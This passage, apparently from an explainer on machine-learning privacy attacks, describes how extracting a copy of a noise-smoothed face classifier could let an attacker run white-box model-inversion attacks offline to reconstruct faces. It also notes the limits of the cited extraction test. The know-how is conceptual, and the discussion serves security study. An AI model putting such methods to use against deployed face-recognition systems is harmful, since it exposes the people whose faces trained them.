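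Extraction could also let an attacker get around the protection against face reconstruction. An attacker who has trained an accurate copy of a smoothed classifier can run it without noise and see its confidence scores and weights. Kahla and colleagues note that white-box attacks have no query limit, because the attacker can run the network offline. A white-box inversion attack on the copy might then recover faces that the label-only attack could not. The extraction test used ten classes of everyday objects and animals, so it doesn't show how many queries an attacker would need to copy a network that recognizes 1,000 people.
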